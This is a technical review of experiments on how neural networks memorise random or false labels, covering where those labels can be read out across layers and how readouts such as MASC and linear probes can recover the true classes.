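To explain benign memorisation, Anagnostidis and colleagues define a network's capacity as the largest number of images n for which training can fit every possible labelling within t weight updates. A ResNet18 has enough capacity for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, so it can store their random labels one by one. Augmentation produces far more than 50,000 distinct images.

They tested this by making B fixed versions of each image and giving every version its own random label. Fitting became harder as B grew, and when B was large enough the network could not fit the labels within 980,000 updates. When all versions of an image instead shared one random label, K-nearest-neighbours accuracy on the true classes rose with B and passed that of the untrained network. They hypothesise that a network that cannot store every version separately has to give versions of the same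 image similar codes, and then needs to store only one label per image. Codes that are little affected by cropping and colour changes also tend to group images by class, as work on self-supervised learning had already shown.

Training with augmentation made the codes less sensitive to it. Anagnostidis and colleagues divided the average distance between the codes of two versions of an image by the average distance between the codes of different images. This ratio was 0.867 in the untrained network and 0.989 after training on random labels without augmentation. After training with augmentation, it was 0.680 for random labels and 0.691 for true labels.

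Another experiment shows that the benefit of augmentation under random labels depends on the versions being recognisably the same picture, not just on having more images with the same label. For each of 1,000 images, Anagnostidis and colleagues replaced the augmented versions with 50 different photographs of the same true class, all with that image's random label. The readout's accuracy was 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation. With true labels the order was reversed, at 82.7% for the new photographs and 69.7% for ordinary augmentation.

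### Rewinding the last convolutional layer

In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) read the codes and then changed the weights. They shuffled some of the training labels and trained several convolutional networks until the networks had memorised the shuffled labels. They first measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the classes at each layer, using manifold capacity. This is the largest ratio of the number of classes to the code length at which, for most ways of dividing the classes into two groups, a flat boundary can still separate the groups. Capacity is about 2/50 = 0.04 when each class consists of 50 unrelated images.

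When test accuracy was highest, the capacity of images grouped by their shuffled labels was close to this minimum at every layer. By the end of training, it had risen sharply in the late layers, while the capacity of the same images grouped by true label had fallen there. Capacity in the early layers hardly changed. These results agree with those from the nearest-neighbour readouts.

Stephenson and colleagues then took a VGG-16 network after 1,000 passes through CIFAR-100 and rewound only one layer's weights to their values at an earlier pass. Rewinding the last convolutional layer, with the three linear layers after it unchanged, brought test accuracy back to more than 90% of its best value during training. Ketha and Ramaswamy, describing the same result, attribute the recovery to the early layers instead.

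The experiment shows that the harm to test accuracy depended on late changes to that layer, but the layer may not have held all the memorised labels, since altering one layer can disrupt a process that uses several. Stephenson and colleagues also found that the weights of early layers took longer to settle than those of late layers, although the arrangement of the early codes barely changed. A layer's weights can therefore keep changing in ways that such measurements of its codes do not detect.

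### Memorisation spread across layers

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) made the strongest challenge to the "last layers" view in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* They trained two ResNets and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), usually with 10% of the labels changed to a wrong class.

They first compared the gradients, which determine how each weight changes in training. The 10% of images with false labels contributed about as much to the gradient as the other 90%, and no layer received a disproportionate share from them. The two contributions pointed in nearly opposite directions at every layer for most of the time the network was learning the false labels.

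Next they rewound single layers, as Stephenson and colleagues had done, but measured accuracy on the mislabelled training images, counting the false label as correct. This accuracy stayed below 20% until the 30th pass through the training data, yet rewinding one of the final layers to its state before that pass had little effect on the trained network's accuracy on these images. The layers that mattered most differed between architectures and datasets, and were also important for correctly labelled images.

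These results do not directly contradict those of Stephenson and colleagues, who measured recovery on test images, used different architectures and included networks trained with half of the labels shuffled.

In a third experiment, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the falsely labelled images their false labels. The retrained layer had never received those labels, so the information must have been in the other layers. If the false labels do not return, that does not show the reset layer held them, because retraining may have found a different solution. When one layer was retrained on MNIST, for instance, accuracy on the false labels rose above 70% before ending below 10%.

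Maini and colleagues then looked for individual units, counting each channel in a convolutional layer as one unit. For each of 1,000 correctly and 1,000 falsely labelled images, they repeatedly switched off the most influential remaining unit until the network's prediction changed. Falsely labelled images needed an average of 5.1 removals and correctly labelled ones 15.7. The units were scattered over many layers, in similar proportions for both groups. Maini and colleagues conclude that a small number of units across the network hold each memorised label.

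The low number of removals could also mean that the prediction is fragile. A photograph of a frog labelled "truck" still has all the features of a frog, so a small disturbance may be enough to change the prediction to "frog". The count measures this fragility, not how many units the prediction depends on, and a fragile prediction could depend weakly on hundreds of them.

However, a network can be made to store its false labels in chosen units. Maini and colleagues developed example-tied dropout, in which some units are always active in training and others are active only for particular images. After training, they switched off the image-specific units.

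| Dataset | Correctly labelled images, before → after | Falsely labelled images, before → after | Test images, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The first two columns give accuracy against the given labels. Many of the correctly labelled images that the network now got wrong were unusual or ambiguous, or had a wrong label in the original dataset. With ordinary dropout, the network still fitted 99.5% of the false labels on CIFAR-10. Example-tied dropout changes the training, so it shows where a network can store labels, which may not be where an ordinarily trained network stores them.

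### Where labels are readable and where they are stored

A readout finds the layer at which a label becomes easy to recover from the code, whereas rewinding, retraining and ablation (switching parts off) test which weights the network needs to produce that label, so their answers can differ. In an invented example, the first layer of a small network gives each image two numbers, and the second layer keeps only the second number.

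| Image | True label | Given label | First-layer code | Second-layer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | frog | frog | (0, −1) | −1 |
| B | truck | truck | (1, 1) | 1 |
| C | frog | frog | (10, −1) | −1 |
| D | frog | truck | (11, 1) | 1 |
| E | frog | frog | (20, −1) | −1 |
| F | truck | truck | (21, 1) | 1 |

D is the image with the false label. Training changed the first layer's weights so that D's second number went from −1 to 1.

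The first layer stores the false label of D, a frog labelled as a truck, but k-nearest-neighbours can read that label only in the second layer. With k = 1 and each image's own code left out, it matches none of the six given labels in the first layer, because every image's nearest neighbour there has the other label. It matches all six in the second layer, which makes it seem that the second layer fitted the labels. However, if a researcher resets the second layer and retrains it on only the five correctly labelled images, the network still classifies D as a truck, because D's first-layer code lies exactly halfway between those of B and F. Any straight boundary that puts B and F among the trucks therefore puts D there too. Rewinding the first layer would make the network classify D as a frog again.

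A linear readout fitted to the first-layer codes of the other five images would also label D a truck. So the layer at which a label becomes readable depends on both the readout and the network.

One of Maini and colleagues' results supports the readout experiments. The final layer of a ResNet is a linear classifier, so retraining it on correctly labelled images is the same as fitting a linear readout to the last hidden layer. When the retrained network predicts the false labels again, those labels must already have been readable from that hidden layer, as Cohen and colleagues also found with random labels. The disagreement is about how the hidden layer's codes came to be arranged that way.

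Changing the weights can also give misleading results. Later layers adapt to the exact representations they receive, so altering an early layer can stop the network from producing a memorised label that a later layer stores. If two layers each hold enough information to produce the label, altering either one alone will have no effect, and both will seem unimportant.

### Testing the methods on a known location

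Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested methods for locating memorisation on language models in which they already knew where it was. They trained four 12-layer models on a main task with correct labels and a second task with some false ones. Training on the second task could change only two chosen layers. They then used each method to pick the layer most involved in memorisation.

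Retraining layers, or swapping them with layers from a model trained on correct labels, almost always identified one of the two layers. A readout was right just over 60% of the time, compared with 17% for a random guess. The comparison somewhat favours swapping and retraining, because both change whole layers, as the set-up did. Unlike the readouts above, this one had to tell falsely labelled examples from correctly labelled ones, and Dankers and Titov took the layer with the largest improvement as its answer.

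All 12 layers were then trained on 12 text classification tasks with 15% of the labels changed. Altering any single layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two tasks described in detail, undoing it completely required altering 7 to 10 layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones when layers were swapped or retrained, whereas the readout put more weight on deeper layers.

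They propose that the layers gradually move a falsely labelled example from its true class towards its given one. Replacing the bottom six layers stopped this movement in every task, but replacing the top six did so in only a few. Changing an early layer can redirect an example before it has moved far, even though readouts do not recover the false label until later layers. Where the false labels were fitted also depended on the task, and deeper layers mattered more in tasks on which the model generalised well.

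### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, applied both approaches to the same small transformers. One model learned to add four-digit numbers from examples of which 5% had wrong answers. They read its layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to the codes from earlier layers. The lens requires no fitting, so it cannot memorise anything itself. For the first digit of the sums with wrong training answers, the lens gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10% one layer before the end. At the final layer, it gave the correct digit about 0% of the time and the memorised one about 100%.

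A second model, with eight layers, answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The model has to identify the mentor to work out the true answer, but should not need to do so to recall a memorised false one. Linear readouts recovered the false answers with increasing accuracy from layer 4 onwards. But when Du and colleagues removed the linear trace of the mentor's identity from the codes, especially at layer 2, the model became much less likely to give the false answers. The memorised answers thus depended on computations in layers where linear readouts could not yet recover them.

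The addition model gave more support to the "last layers" view. Du and colleagues replaced the activations in its feed-forward units with those from before it had memorised the wrong answers. This removed much of the memorisation and restored perfect accuracy on new sums. The lower layers had less influence than the higher ones, so even the two small models differed in where the important changes happened.

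In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) found signs of memorisation in the first layer of an image classifier. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. For each layer, they used the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights, averaged over many images. A direction of change that affects many images therefore scores much higher than one that affects a single image. They kept only the part of a layer's weights that lay along the k highest-scoring directions.

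With k at about 45 in the first layer, the network was almost as accurate as before on photographs but classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together throughout as k increased. Bernstein and colleagues infer that the network's codes for noise images and photographs had converged by the last layer. This would also explain why the random labels are so easy to read out near the output.

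Noise images are an extreme case, since they have little in common with photographs even at the first layer. When Bernstein and colleagues instead gave 10% of the photographs false labels, the same procedure on the first layer only partly removed the memorised labels. In a late convolutional layer, the procedure separated memorised from ordinary images well when they calculated the Fisher information from correctly labelled images alone, but less well when they included the false labels. The apparent location of memorisation therefore depends partly on the data used to look for it.

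Evidence also conflicts on where language models memorise passages of text word for word. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites one group that found memorised passages produce larger gradients in the lower layers, and another that reduced memorisation by switching off attention in the highest layers. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) traced, layer by layer, how training changed the loss on memorised passages in the Pythia models. The lower layers were the most involved in both memorising and forgetting. Changing a small set of influential weights, mostly in those layers, removed the memorisation from the finished model.

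*Finding DoRI* (2025) argues that image generators only appear to store memorised images in particular layers. Very different activation patterns could lead a diffusion model to produce the same memorised training image, so switching off the units active for one prompt may leave other patterns that still produce it.

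## When a readout generalises better than the network

Researchers can also use readouts to look for the true classes in a network that has fitted false labels. Alain and Bengio's warning that such measurements would be "entirely meaningless" appears in advice on shortening very long codes to prevent overfitting. Ketha and Ramaswamy took the warning to cover any readout of a network trained on false labels, and tested it. In nearly all their networks trained on partly corrupted labels, a readout fitted on the same labels classified new images better than the network did. They call this ability latent generalisation, and measure it by comparing the readout's test accuracy at a hidden layer with the network's own.

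### One subspace for each class

Their main readout, the minimum angle subspace classifier (MASC), works as follows:

1. For each class, collect the codes of the training images with that given label.
2. Add the negative of every code, so that the points balance around zero.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these points spread most, and keep enough of them to account for 99% of the spread. These directions define the class's subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through zero.
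4. For a new code, find the nearest point in each subspace and measure the angle between the code and that point. Predict the class with the smallest angle.

In an invented example, each image's code is two numbers. Four training images labelled "frog" have codes (3, 0), (4, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 4), but the last is really a truck. Their main direction is (1, 0), which accounts for 50/66 = 76% of the spread. Four others labelled "truck" have codes (0, 3), (0, 5), (0, 6) and (2, 0), but the last is really a frog. Their main direction is (0, 1).

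Suppose the readout keeps one direction per class. A new frog with code (4, 2) makes an angle of 27° with the frog line and 63° with the truck line, so MASC labels it a frog. The mislabelled truck lies on the truck line, so MASC gives it its true label. With a 99% threshold, however, each class would need both directions. Both subspaces would then fill the whole plane, so every angle would be zero and MASC could not distinguish the classes.

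Real codes have hundreds of numbers, so the subspaces have more room to differ, but the threshold still matters. For a perceptron trained on MNIST and a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, Ketha and Ramaswamy often got better test accuracy with thresholds of 75%, 50% or 25%, or with a single direction. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, a 99% threshold worked best at corruption degrees of 20% and 40%.

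### Accuracy on new images

Ketha and Ramaswamy trained eight combinations of network and dataset until training accuracy reached 99% or they had made 500 passes through the data. They generally left out dropout, batch normalisation and early stopping, so even the networks trained on true labels had modest test accuracies. The perceptron had four hidden layers of 128, 512, 2,048 and 2,048 units.

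The table gives test accuracies at a corruption degree of 80%, averaged over three runs, with MASC applied to its best layer.

| Network and dataset | Network | MASC, given labels | Gain in points | Relative gain | MASC, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 32.1% | 83.4% | 51.3 | 160% | 95.8% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 28.3% | 85.2% | 56.9 | 201% | 96.1% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 25.6% | 73.9% | 48.3 | 189% | 79.9% |
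| Perceptron, CIFAR-10 | 19.7% | 32.4% | 12.8 | 65% | 48.4% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 18.3% | 29.3% | 11.0 | 60% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 20.0% | 43.9% | 23.9 | 119% | 65.8% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 3.4% | 5.0% | 1.5 | 45% | 15.0% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.1 | 14% | 2.3% |

Ketha and Ramaswamy emphasise relative gains, which make some small improvements look large. AlexNet's 45% relative gain on CIFAR-100 is 1.5 percentage points. They also chose the best layer by its test accuracy, which alone could explain a gain as small as 0.1 points, but not a gain of 51 points.

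The gains generally grew with the corruption degree on the easier datasets. For the perceptron on MNIST, they were 9.6 points at 20% corruption, 23.2 at 40% and 40.7 at 60%. MASC beat every network trained on partly corrupted data except ResNet-18 at 20% corruption, where it was 0.3 points worse.

The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted MASC on the true labels of the same training images. It measures how much class structure a readout can find when given the true labels, which the network never had. The column before it is the fairer comparison with the network, because MASC and the network both used the same corrupted labels.

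### Why averaging helps

The networks' own scores are close to the proportion of true labels in their training sets. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) found that networks fit noisy training sets exactly and "generalize in distribution", so the proportion of false labels predicts their test accuracy. With ten classes and 80% corruption, 28% of the training labels are true, and the three networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST scored between 26% and 32%. At 40% corruption, 64% of the labels are true, and the same networks scored between 61% and 73%.

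Even at 80% corruption, frogs are the largest group among the images labelled "frog". They make up 28%, while each of the nine other classes makes up 8%. A readout that averages over thousands of images can therefore find the true class.

Nearest class mean is the simplest readout of this kind. It averages the codes of each class and assigns a new code to the class whose average is most similar. Let μ_c be the average code of the images that truly belong to class c, and μ the average over all images. If the classes are equally large and the false labels have left no trace in the codes, the expected average for the images labelled c is

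m_c = (1 − p)μ_c + pμ

where p is the corruption degree. The difference between two class averages is then

m_c − m_d = (1 − p)(μ_c − μ_d)

At 80% corruption, the averages are a fifth as far apart as they are with true labels, but the directions between them are the same. With 6,000 images per class, random variation in the averages is usually small enough for a readout to use those directions.

Ketha and Ramaswamy compared MASC with this readout and four others, all fitted on the given labels. Two of the four were logistic regression and K-nearest-neighbours (k = 5, cosine distance). The other two were linear discriminant analysis, which models the classes as clouds of points with the same shape but different averages, and quadratic discriminant analysis, which lets each cloud have its own shape.

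The readouts had broadly similar test accuracies. At 20% and 40% corruption, MASC beat nearest class mean and logistic regression at most layers of the perceptron on MNIST and AlexNet on CIFAR-100. In the convolutional networks, nearest class mean generally did best, and MASC usually beat logistic regression. Nearest class mean also needed the least computation. It stores only one average per class, so its accuracy cannot come from memorising individual images.

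In *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels* (2019), Lee, Yun and colleagues had already used discriminant analysis to improve on networks trained with false labels. They trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 with 60% of the labels changed to other classes. The network scored 55.4% on test images, and a linear discriminant readout of its last hidden layer scored 60.1%.

They then fitted the readout on only the most tightly bunched codes in each class (slightly more than half), because falsely labelled images tended to lie outside the main clusters. This raised accuracy to 67.7%, and combining such readouts from several layers raised it to 75.5%. The gain therefore depends on both what the codes contain and how well the readout ignores false labels.

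### Untrained networks and early stopping

The averaging argument also applies to an untrained network, since its codes cannot depend on the labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted MASC to the codes of randomly initialised networks, using the corrupted labels. Above 20% corruption, MASC's test accuracy on these codes exceeded that of the trained networks.

MASC was usually more accurate on at least one layer of the trained network than on the untrained network. The exceptions were, at 80% corruption, the perceptron on MNIST and AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet and, at 100%, the convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. The 51-point gain in the first row of the table comes from one of these exceptions, where MASC did better on untrained codes. The gain therefore shows how poorly the trained network's output reflects the true classes, but not that training improved the codes.

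At its best point earlier in training, the perceptron classified more than 90% of the MNIST test images correctly, even at 80% corruption, compared with 83% for MASC after training. On CIFAR-100, however, when corruption was below 60%, MASC was more accurate than AlexNet had been at any point in training.

At 100% corruption the given labels contain no information about the classes, but MASC can still use the true labels. With them it scored 95% on MNIST and 69% on Fashion-MNIST, while the networks were at chance. The MNIST score is not very remarkable, because Alain and Bengio's linear readouts reached 98% on an untrained network.

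Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared codes without fitting a readout to any labels. For each test image, they found its nearest neighbour in one set of codes, A, and looked up that neighbour's rank by distance in another set, B. Their measure, the information imbalance, is

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank in B

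where N is the number of images and the nearest neighbour has rank 0. It is 0 if the nearest neighbours in A are always nearest in B too, and about 1 if the two sets are unrelated. Comparing Δ(A → B) with Δ(B → A) indicates which set is more informative.

In very wide networks, hidden codes learned with moderate label noise were about as informative as those learned from true labels. The ten sums in the output layer were much more sensitive to the noise. Even two networks trained on the same noisy labels disagreed there, which suggests that most of the damage is in the last layer. In a related experiment, *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching* (Gupta et al., 2026) found that early layers trained with noise could not memorise perfectly when joined to deeper layers trained without it.

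But label noise may have changed the hidden codes little simply because training of any kind changed them little. Umar and colleagues found that, in their widest networks, codes learned from true labels and codes from random weights also predicted each other's neighbours. Training on fully random labels did change the codes, and made them less informative than codes from random weights.

### Readouts that generalise and still repeat false labels

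Ketha and Ramaswamy also used MASC to relabel the training images, then retrained the networks on the new labels. The table shows the share of false labels that MASC replaced with true ones for six networks at 80% corruption.

| Network and dataset | Corrected by MASC fitted on given labels | Corrected by MASC fitted on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 7.8% | 99.96% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 72.1% | 97.9% |
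| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Perceptron, CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 5.5% | 85.4% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.1% | 95.3% |

On the perceptron's MNIST codes, MASC classified 83% of new digits correctly but corrected fewer than 8% of the false labels in the training set. On the convolutional network's codes, its test accuracy was almost the same, at 85%, but it corrected 72% of the false labels. A readout's test accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how many false training labels it corrects.

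These figures do not measure how many false labels the network stored, because Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted MASC on the same images. When they fitted it on true labels instead, it assigned almost all of the perceptron's training digits to their true class, so it can follow either set of labels.

Overall accuracy against true labels can also mislead, because many of the given labels are still true. At 40% corruption with 100 classes, 60.4% of the given labels are true, so a readout that repeated every one would reach that accuracy. Ketha and Ramaswamy report that MASC reached about 60% on AlexNet's CIFAR-100 training images at this corruption degree, which is no better, and take this as evidence that the codes retain the true classes. In the relabelling experiment, MASC corrected only 0.4% of the false labels at the same degree.

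The evidence from the perceptron on MNIST is much stronger. At 40% corruption, MASC applied to its 512-unit layer predicted the true label for over 90% of the training images. Only 64% of the given labels were true, so MASC must have corrected at least 26/36 = 72% of the false ones.

Retraining on the new labels improved test accuracy considerably for the convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but had little effect for the perceptron on CIFAR-10 and AlexNet on CIFAR-100, where MASC had corrected few labels. For AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 20% corruption, relabelling nearly doubled the number of false labels, because MASC corrected 6% of the false ones but made 24% of the true ones false. The method also needs some true labels, since Ketha and Ramaswamy used a fifth of the test set to choose the layer and decide when to stop.

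In the reverse experiment described earlier, MASC fitted randomised labels on the codes of cleanly trained networks. At 80% corruption, it fitted nearly all the labels on the codes of both AlexNets and of the perceptron trained on CIFAR-10. The relative gains imply that it fitted about 42% of the labels for the convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST and 36% on MNIST, not far above the 28% that were still true. On the AlexNets' codes, the readouts fitted to randomised labels often matched or exceeded the networks' own test accuracy. A readout can therefore store thousands of false labels and still classify new images well.

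### How the difference develops during training

In their March 2026 follow-up, Ketha and Ramaswamy measured MASC's accuracy at regular points during training. Each time, they refitted it on the corrupted labels and scored it on test images.

In most networks, MASC and the network improved together over the first few passes through the data and peaked at about the same time. The network's test accuracy then fell sharply as it fitted the false labels, while MASC's accuracy at the best layers usually fell less and levelled off higher. So the gap appears mainly because the network gets worse, and the readout rarely keeps improving after the network peaks.

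In ResNet-18, by contrast, MASC's accuracy at the first measured layer was nearly flat throughout training, and at high corruption it was always well above the network's. That layer's codes are among the longest in ResNet-18, and in other networks too, MASC tended to be most accurate at the layers with the longest codes.

Logistic regression behaved more like the networks. In most of them, its accuracy at one or two layers rose and then fell along with the network's. At many other layers, its accuracy ended below MASC's. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that logistic regression does worse because it is fitted to reproduce the corrupted labels, whereas MASC only summarises the codes of each class. Regularising the regression more strongly or stopping its training earlier might have narrowed the difference.

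### A linear version and a change to the weights

The next layer of a network can easily draw the flat boundaries that a linear readout uses. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore asked whether MASC is linear, and proved that it is not. Let x be a code and p₁, …, p_k perpendicular directions of length 1 that define the subspace of class c. The nearest point to x in that subspace is

x_c = (x · p₁)p₁ + … + (x · p_k)p_k

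The cosine of the angle between x and x_c is the length of x_c divided by the length of x. Since the length of x is the same for every class, the smallest angle belongs to the class with the largest value of

(x · p₁)² + … + (x · p_k)²

This sum contains squares and products of the numbers in x, so MASC is a quadratic classifier and its boundaries can curve. It also gives x and −x the same label.

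Their linear alternative is the vector linear probe intermediate-layer classifier (VeLPIC). For each class c, it keeps only the main direction v_c, reversed if the class's training codes have a negative average along it. VeLPIC assigns a code x to the class with the largest x · v_c. In the example with frogs and trucks, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the code (4, 2) scores 4 for frog and 2 for truck.

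VeLPIC often beat MASC, especially at high corruption, so much of the class information was available to a linear readout. MASC did much better in the early layers of ResNet-18, and better in some layers of other networks. At high corruption, VeLPIC almost always beat logistic regression later in training. Both are linear, so logistic regression was less accurate there because it found worse flat boundaries, not because flat boundaries were inadequate.

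Ketha and Ramaswamy also transferred VeLPIC's gain to the network. They replaced the output layer's weights for each class c with v_c and set the biases to zero. The network then made the same predictions as VeLPIC at the last hidden layer. This required no further training and used only the corrupted labels.

In most cases, this change immediately raised the network's test accuracy in the later part of training. ResNet-18 was the main exception, because no readout of its later layers beat the network. At lower corruption degrees, the change made ResNet-18 worse.

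In some cases, Ketha and Ramaswamy also measured the changed networks' accuracy on the corrupted training labels. Except at 100% corruption, accuracy levelled off near the share of labels that were true. A network that gave every training image its true class would have an accuracy equal to that share, so the change seems to have removed most of the memorised predictions.

The false labels could still be recovered from the hidden codes, which the change did not alter. The convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had 250 units in the last hidden layer, so their output layers had only 2,510 adjustable numbers. At 80% corruption there were about 43,000 false labels, yet the original networks matched 95% and 92% of all the given labels. The output layers were far too small to store so many arbitrary labels alone, so the codes must have carried much of the information.

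The same codes can therefore support one linear classifier that predicts the true classes and another that reproduces the false labels. A network with poor test accuracy may still keep information about the true classes in its codes, and a readout of those codes can have good test accuracy even if the network has memorised false labels.

The improvement did not always last. In single runs, Ketha and Ramaswamy changed the weights after 40 passes and then trained on the corrupted labels for another 60. Test accuracy often fell again, though usually not as far as without the change. The perceptron on CIFAR-10 at 80% corruption ended up worse. The convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST kept most of the improvement at low and moderate corruption.

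### Correct answers in language models

Du and colleagues looked for correct answers in small language models that had memorised wrong ones. The models generalised almost perfectly, so the readouts had little room to improve on their test accuracy. The researchers instead examined the training examples with false answers.

The addition model had four layers and learned from 40,000 sums, 2,000 of them with wrong answers. Each wrong answer differed from the correct one in every digit, so the model could not get any part of it by adding. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all of these 2,000 sums, although it had been trained only on wrong answers for them. It began to memorise the wrong answers after about 5,000 steps.

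The logit lens experiment showed that the correct digit was still detectable in the second-to-last layer. Du and colleagues preferred the lens to a fitted readout here because a linear readout could learn the task itself. It could reach 50% accuracy on new sums by memorising which first digit usually goes with each pair of leading digits. They found a similar pattern with the lens in a larger model, built like Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained from random weights on the same task.

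When Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit of a sum for which the model had memorised a wrong answer, the model completed the correct answer almost perfectly. Memorising the wrong answer had not removed its ability to add those numbers.

The second model, studied with linear readouts, answered two-step questions about invented people. Its training set had 6,400 questions, 320 of them with false answers. By the end of training, it reproduced the memorised false answers almost perfectly and also answered nearly all of 1,600 new questions correctly.

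Du and colleagues took the questions with false answers, fitted a linear readout to the correct answers for 80% of them, and tested it on the other 20%. At layer 5, the readout predicted the correct answer more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The test set had only 64 questions, but 30% of those is about 19 correct answers, while chance would give about three.

The readout had to be tested on questions left out of the fitting, because a linear readout of 256-number codes may be able to reproduce any answers to the 256 questions used to fit it. The small fitting set may also have lowered the accuracy, so the codes may have contained the correct answer more than 30% of the time.

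Du and colleagues deliberately kept the proportion of false answers low, at 5% in the main experiments, and expect generalisation to collapse if that proportion rises far enough. Ketha and Ramaswamy did not test transformers. It remains open whether readouts would outperform a language model trained on mostly false answers, as they did with image classifiers.

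## Asking a readout to predict random labels

Readouts of cleanly trained networks can fit thousands of false labels that the networks were never given. Some researchers measure this ability by fitting a readout to random labels and recording its accuracy. Language researchers usually interpret that accuracy as the readout's own capacity to memorise. Becker and colleagues instead use it to measure how much an image classifier has memorised about its training images. The accuracy depends on both the readout and the codes, so neither interpretation is safe without further controls.

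### How many random labels a flat boundary can fit

For linear readouts and two classes, the limit follows from a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Take N codes of d numbers each, in general position, which here means that no d of them lie on the same flat surface through the origin. There are 2^N ways to give each code one of two labels. The number of these labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

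F(N, d) = 2 × Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} (N−1 choose k)

If every label is the result of a fair coin toss, a boundary can therefore fit all of them with probability F(N, d)/2^N.

The formula comes from adding one code at a time. Each separable labelling of the first N codes extends to at least one separable labelling of the larger set, because the new code can take the label of whichever side of the boundary it falls on. It extends to two if some separating boundary can pass exactly through the new code, because a slight tilt can then put that code on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through the new code removes one dimension of freedom, so F(N, d−1) of the labellings extend to two. Hence F(N+1, d) = F(N, d) + F(N, d−1), and the sum above follows.

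At N = 2d, the sum contains half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients, so the probability is one half. For example, with four codes of two numbers each, a line through the origin can separate 8 of the 16 labellings. Most readouts include a constant term, which acts as an extra dimension and moves the halfway point to N = 2(d + 1).

| Code length d | Images N | Probability of fitting every random label |
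|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1,000 | 78% |
| 512 | 50,000 | less than 1 in 10^13,800 |
| 16,384 | 30,000 | all but certain (failure less than 1 in 10^50) |

With 512 numbers per image, the probability that a linear readout can fit random two-class labels drops from above 99.99% for 900 images to about 0.01% for 1,150. The table uses the lengths of the last and earliest ResNet-18 codes that Ketha and Ramaswamy used. On 30,000 images, a linear readout of the early layer could fit any random two-class labels regardless of what the network had learned, but a linear readout of the last layer could not.

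Cover's theorem only concerns perfect fits, but a readout that can't fit every label may still do better than chance. If a linear readout minimises the squared error and all images influence the fit about equally, its expected accuracy on the images used to fit it is Φ(√(h/(1 − h))), where h = d/N and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 50,000 images, this gives 54% for codes of 512 numbers and 76% for codes of 16,384. Random-label accuracy could therefore fall from 76% in an early layer to 54% in the last one only because the codes get shorter.

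Real codes often vary mainly in a few directions. A separating boundary may then exist but depend on differences so small that ordinary training would take a very long time to find it. The theorem also does not cover readouts with many classes. Researchers therefore usually measure a readout's capacity by experiment.

### Control tasks for words

The best-known method comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They fitted readouts to codes from the language model ELMo to predict each word's part of speech. They wanted to know whether the codes represented parts of speech or the readout had just learned which words are nouns.

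The control task assigns each distinct word one of 45 tags at random, with the same probabilities as the real tags' frequencies. The word keeps its tag in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as a verb. A readout can predict these tags only by identifying the word from its code and memorising its tag.

Zhang and colleagues gave each image its own random label. Here, every occurrence of a word has the same random label, so a readout can apply the labels it memorised to new sentences. Its accuracy on those sentences can't exceed the fraction of their words that also occurred in the fitting data, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

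Hewitt and Liang define a readout's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Readout | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, code first reduced to 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

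Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the readout raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. The larger readout's high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such readouts, did not consistently help. But on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a readout with two hidden layers was more accurate than simpler readouts, including linear ones, even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned them all for selectivity.

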